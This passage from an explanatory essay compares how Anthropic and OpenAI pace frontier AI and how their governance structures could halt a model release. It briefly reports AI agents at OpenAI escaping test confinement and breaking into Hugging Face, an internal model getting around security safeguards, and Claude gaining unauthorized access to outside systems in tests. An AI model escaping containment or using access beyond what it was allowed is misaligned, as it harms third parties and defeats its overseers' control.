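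The last item on Amodei's list is a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of all shares, it was worth about $88 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation the Associated Press reported after the first day of trading. Every shareholder pays for it in proportion to their stake. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their wealth, which would come to $112 billion if each stake is worth $20 billion. These are very large gifts, though the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is a much larger share of its company. The founders' pledge weakens the suspicion that they are motivated by money, but it is a personal promise and gives nobody control over the company. A fund that holds Anthropic stock also gains when Anthropic grows, so neither pledge makes it easier for the company to stop.

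Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive and sees no sinister scheme behind them. He thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways that are not obvious to the public. Even with a generous allowance for this, the Pentagon and Mythos decisions are hard to explain by profit alone.

### The essays on pacing

In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI was helping to build AI. The second was his alarm at an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents under test regained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, counts more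 than 17,000 separate actions in the attack, which lasted a weekend. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He added that less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

In 2023 he thought slowing down made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research on the current models could greatly reduce the risk.

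His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. In October it gave this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the six received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

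The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China.

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. It would move more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work. If the work isn't finished by January, Anthropic will wait longer, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

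Delaying a model by six weeks is a real sacrifice when, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. The delay also affects public shareholders, since he announced it eleven days after the shares began trading. But smaller-scale research will continue and make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay," according to a footnote to the essay, which TechCrunch reported and Slashdot carried in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

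The bigger restrictions depend on Congress. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. He also wants government agencies to have the power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities. In June, Anthropic said it would support a full pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune (2026)).

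This is consistent with the race to the top, because a company that stops alone falls behind and loses its influence. It also means that Anthropic has so far committed to waiting only weeks, and that a longer wait depends on other people.

### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI's response was unusually warm, given that its leaders had quarreled with Amodei for six years. Within a day of the September essay, Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing the frontier. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called giving evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same." Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, posted that "Dario is right" (*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin, 2026).

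Altman's promise is the clearest example of the race to the top, since he named both the practice and the person he got it from. But it is still only a promise, and it won't count for much until OpenAI gives the evaluators access.

OpenAI's other moves are harder to credit to Anthropic. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it did so after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress. They also want to limit how capable AI ultimately becomes, though neither Altman nor Brockman has said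 what that limit should be.

OpenAI has sometimes been first. Amodei noted in a footnote to his November essay that OpenAI began assessing the risks of training and using models internally in the summer of 2026, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

The most common example of Anthropic's influence is the safety framework. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three link stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. The order fits Amodei's theory, but Dubach points out that the companies may have developed similar policies because they faced similar pressure from regulators. Governments were certainly asking for such policies, and OpenAI (2025) described its framework in an update on its voluntary commitments, written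 for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Anthropic's policy probably gave the other companies a model, and government pressure gave them a reason to write their own.

Companies can also copy each other's loopholes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a line to its framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune (2025)). Ten months later Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop. No evidence shows that one caused the other, but Anthropic was supposed to raise its rivals' safety standards and had instead moved closer to OpenAI's position.

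### How the two companies behave now

Anthropic's willingness to publish criticism of itself is one of the better arguments that it is avoiding OpenAI's path. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. It attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

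Anthropic had the right to veto that review but let METR publish it without redactions. It was less open in November, when METR had much greater access and studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster, which may well be true, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

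In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Both companies have lost control of models during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other people's systems. An outside partner had built the tests, told Claude it was in a simulation, and mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed the fourth. It then searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked to escape their confinement, which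 is more alarming than using a connection somebody else left open. But a difference in severity between two incidents is a weak basis for ranking the companies.

The two companies also responded similarly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, to improve safety. OpenAI has also written that certain safety bars should come first if meeting them requires slower growth in capabilities.

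In Anthropic's favor, outside evaluators are already working in its offices. Otherwise the two companies look more alike than they did in 2024, when OpenAI's superalignment team collapsed and its leader went to Anthropic. Cotra thinks neither company makes structured claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models only to pass them.

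### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but that his sincerity doesn't matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that no AI company should regulate itself. He says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was worried enough to write an essay but not enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

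Karpf is especially skeptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government puts those supervisors there and can punish a bank that ignores them. METR has no such power. Karpf expects evaluators who work beside much better-paid Anthropic staff to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001.

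Amodei's November proposals partly address this criticism. He asked for mandatory testing and for regulators who could halt training, and said that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to regulate itself would not ask for these things. METR's reviews also suggest that its staff have not been captured yet. But Karpf is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, and until Congress passes a law, Anthropic decides how long it waits.

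Mowshowitz accepts much more of Anthropic's case but is still not reassured. He thinks a company can be the best one available and still be inadequate to the problem. Amodei believes that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If he is wrong, a company that leads the race to the top is also leading a race to build something nobody can control, and its rivals copy its speed along with its safeguards. Mowshowitz also points out that Amodei admits a company can raise its rivals' standards from second place.

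Amodei replies that Anthropic has more influence at the front of the field, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The first claim is plausible, but his argument also needs the extra influence to outweigh the harm of speeding up AI development, and he has not shown that it does. The second is reassuring only if Anthropic would recognize the evidence in time, and METR doubts that the methods in its August report would detect a higher risk.

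## Who can stop each company when safety costs money

Amodei and his critic Karpf agree that an AI company's good intentions are not enough. Amodei wants regulators who can halt training. Until Congress creates them, an order to stop has to come from inside the company, so it matters who can give that order and who can reverse it.

### OpenAI's controls

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the corporation that runs the business and can remove any of them, while investors can do neither. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces these powers to an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. Under the same agreement, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*,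 by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, adds that the Foundation can veto major transactions.

An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee doesn't ordinarily make this decision, so to stop a release it has to notice a problem and overrule the chief executive.

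The main weakness is that the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves. When Fried and Reiter wrote, all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the corporation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the corporation's board only as a non-voting observer, so the Foundation now has the two separate directors that the attorneys general required. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

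Investors cannot vote to end this arrangement. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and OpenAI has to notify Delaware's attorney general before significantly changing its governance. No public official has comparable oversight of Anthropic's structure, because Anthropic was never a charity.

### Anthropic's trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, but it decided this was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows such a company's directors to weigh the public interest against profit, but does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this.

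Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe Anthropic's trust, which they helped draft as the company's outside lawyers, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its five trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T. At first this stock let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can request information from the company, though it may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to the forum writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

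The lawyers also let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision Morley and colleagues called a failsafe. The required supermajority would grow over the years as the technology became more powerful.

Anthropic did not publish the full terms. As late as October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the private trust agreement. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, also complained about undisclosed rules. So for three years Anthropic presented the trust as protection against commercial pressure, while outsiders couldn't check how easily investors could remove it.

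### After the share offering

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The result appeared a month later in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It describes five classes of stock:

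| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
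| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that without a majority, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, notes that the group excludes Mann, whom the company still calls a cofounder.

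Anthropic justifies founder control by saying in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," as quoted in a Reuters article that Ya Libnan carried as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Founder control solves the problem that Hart and Zingales described, but it does so by trusting the founders. The polluting bidder in their example could not take over Anthropic, because someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the votes.

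The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, although many reports say it chooses four. Shareholders elect another three, which means the founders do, and two of these are Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

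The trust and the founders can therefore each count on three votes on the board. The seventh director, who may break ties, has to be acceptable to both.

Four of the five trustees are in place: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are distinguished, and Bernanke, at least, is used to making unpopular decisions, but none is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that giving five people this much responsibility is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

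According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Anthropic's filing denies its trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work mainly through the directors they choose. Some accounts overstate the trustees' power. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that the trust can delay or stop the release of a model, a power that OpenAI's safety committee has but the trust does not.

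### Who can end the trust

The terms for ending the trust have changed too. Under the 2023 design, a large enough group of stockholders could have ended it without the founders' unanimous consent. After the offering, NPR reported that dissolving the trust would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder could block it.

It is less clear how well the shareholder vote protects the trust from the founders. If their 50.1% counts towards the majority, seven founders who agreed could end the trust by themselves; otherwise, they would need other shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which suggests that the founders do need help. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard scholar of amoral drift, told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model, founders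 and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights." Most employees have money at stake and work for the founders, so they are not an ideal check on the founders.

The trust becomes more important if the founders leave. Once their special share is gone, they lose their guaranteed majority in elections for the other directors, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. But many people at both companies expect the most dangerous decisions about AI to come within a few years, when most of the founders will probably still be there.

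### Guardians who do too much

In May 2026, before Anthropic disclosed its new terms, Fried and Reiter published the most detailed comparison of the two companies' controls. They call the people who run the Foundation and the trust "mission guardians." These guardians can put the mission above investors' wishes and largely choose their own successors.

The usual worry is that guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing by resisting founders, investors and employees, who can make their lives difficult. Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission.

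Their precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission." For about twenty years, the two sides settled disputes privately. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the agreement with the company's licensee in Israel, because they thought selling ice cream there was inconsistent with the mission.

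Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted when, in 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

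Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit's directors nearly destroyed the company by firing Altman, and several of the researchers best known for caring about safety later left to start competitors. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are a small basis for a theory. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The OpenAI example only partly fits their theory, since WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of product safety. In both cases the guardians lost to a stronger party. Unilever found a way around the Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft. This could mean that guardians need more power, or that they should explain themselves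 better before using it.

In their paper, Fried and Reiter advise companies to copy Anthropic's failsafe, which they call a "kill switch." Investors who can dismiss the guardians have less to fear from them, and guardians who know they can be dismissed will be more careful. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such guardians are also more likely to do too little.

The new terms make this part of Fried and Reiter's analysis out of date, because outside investors can no longer use the kill switch without every founder's agreement. If the trustees and founders agree on an expensive safety measure, shareholders who dislike it can complain or sell their shares, but they can't dismiss the trustees. The trustees are now safer from investors than Fried and Reiter supposed, but they depend more on the founders.

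The trust's designers had hoped that safety and profit would rarely conflict. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's founders believed safety and commercial success went together. They described the trust as a "modest experiment" that needed both commitment and flexibility. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more doubtful about what the trust can do in a conflict. He told Ortutay that trustees who object to a decision would have to replace directors to change it, and might lack the power to replace most of the board.

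### A three-month delay

Suppose each company has finished a major model, and its directors vote to delay the release by three months for extra safety tests. If the delay pushed Anthropic's shares 5% below their first-day closing price, the company's market value would fall by about $88 billion. The trustees would lose nothing, but each founder would lose at least $1 billion on paper, and employees would together lose about $11.6 billion, based on NPR's estimate of their holdings.

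The directors might never get to vote on whether to release a model. At OpenAI, that decision normally belongs to the chief executive. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on a release. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Novartis head Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, but a chief executive who is convinced that a model is safe may see no reason to ask the board.

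If OpenAI's directors voted for the delay, an investor would struggle to argue that they should have put profit first, because on safety questions the directors may consider only the mission. Microsoft could not remove any of them, despite its large stake. The Foundation could remove them all, but most of them also sit on its own board. If the corporation's directors wanted to end the delay after a month, the safety committee could order it to continue.

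They would be more exposed to pressure from their own staff. Altman and hundreds of employees could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, and nothing in the 2025 restructuring prevents that. But a three-month wait would provoke staff much less than dismissing Altman without a proper explanation did, and some might even support it.

At Anthropic, the outcome depends mostly on the founders. If they support the delay, it is very unlikely to be overturned. The founders and the trust together elect the board, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry no votes on general matters, though both could still put pressure on the company as suppliers of computing power. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado whom Tangermann quotes, thinks the real constraint would be "the fact that Anthropic needs money." A three-month delay probably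 wouldn't use up the money of a company that had just raised more than $100 billion, but a year's delay might, given its spending commitments.

Suppose the founders oppose the delay, but the trust's three directors and the seventh director outvote the other three. The founders can't dismiss the trust's directors, and they apparently can't remove the seventh director unless the trust agrees, though they could later refuse to approve a new one. Their only other formal option is to end the trust, which one dissenting founder could prevent. Organizing a shareholder vote at a public company also takes weeks, so much of the three months would have passed before the founders could win.

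A threat by Anthropic's founders to leave would work faster. They run the company, so the directors would have to consider how it would manage without them. OpenAI's board lost the support of most of its staff after dismissing one founder and demoting another, and Anthropic's board could lose seven founders at once. The directors would also find it harder to resist if the seventh board seat were empty, because the board could then split three to three. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the certificate in force before the offering. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei would cast the deciding vote.

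The companies differ more if the directors vote to release the model and the guardians want to wait. At OpenAI, the safety committee can order a delay. At Anthropic, the trustees would have to replace their three directors with people who agreed with them, and even then they might never get a majority, because they would still need the vote of a seventh director whom the founders' committee had approved.

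On paper, then, OpenAI now has the stronger safety check. It works only if the committee is willing to overrule Altman, and most directors of the Foundation it belongs to also sit on the board of his company. Anthropic's trustees don't have that dual role, but they can't order the company to stop.

Neither company's guardians can make a competitor wait. If OpenAI held back a model for three months, Anthropic could release its own and take some of OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI could do the same if Anthropic waited. Fried and Reiter therefore think that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good unless the rest of the industry has them too.
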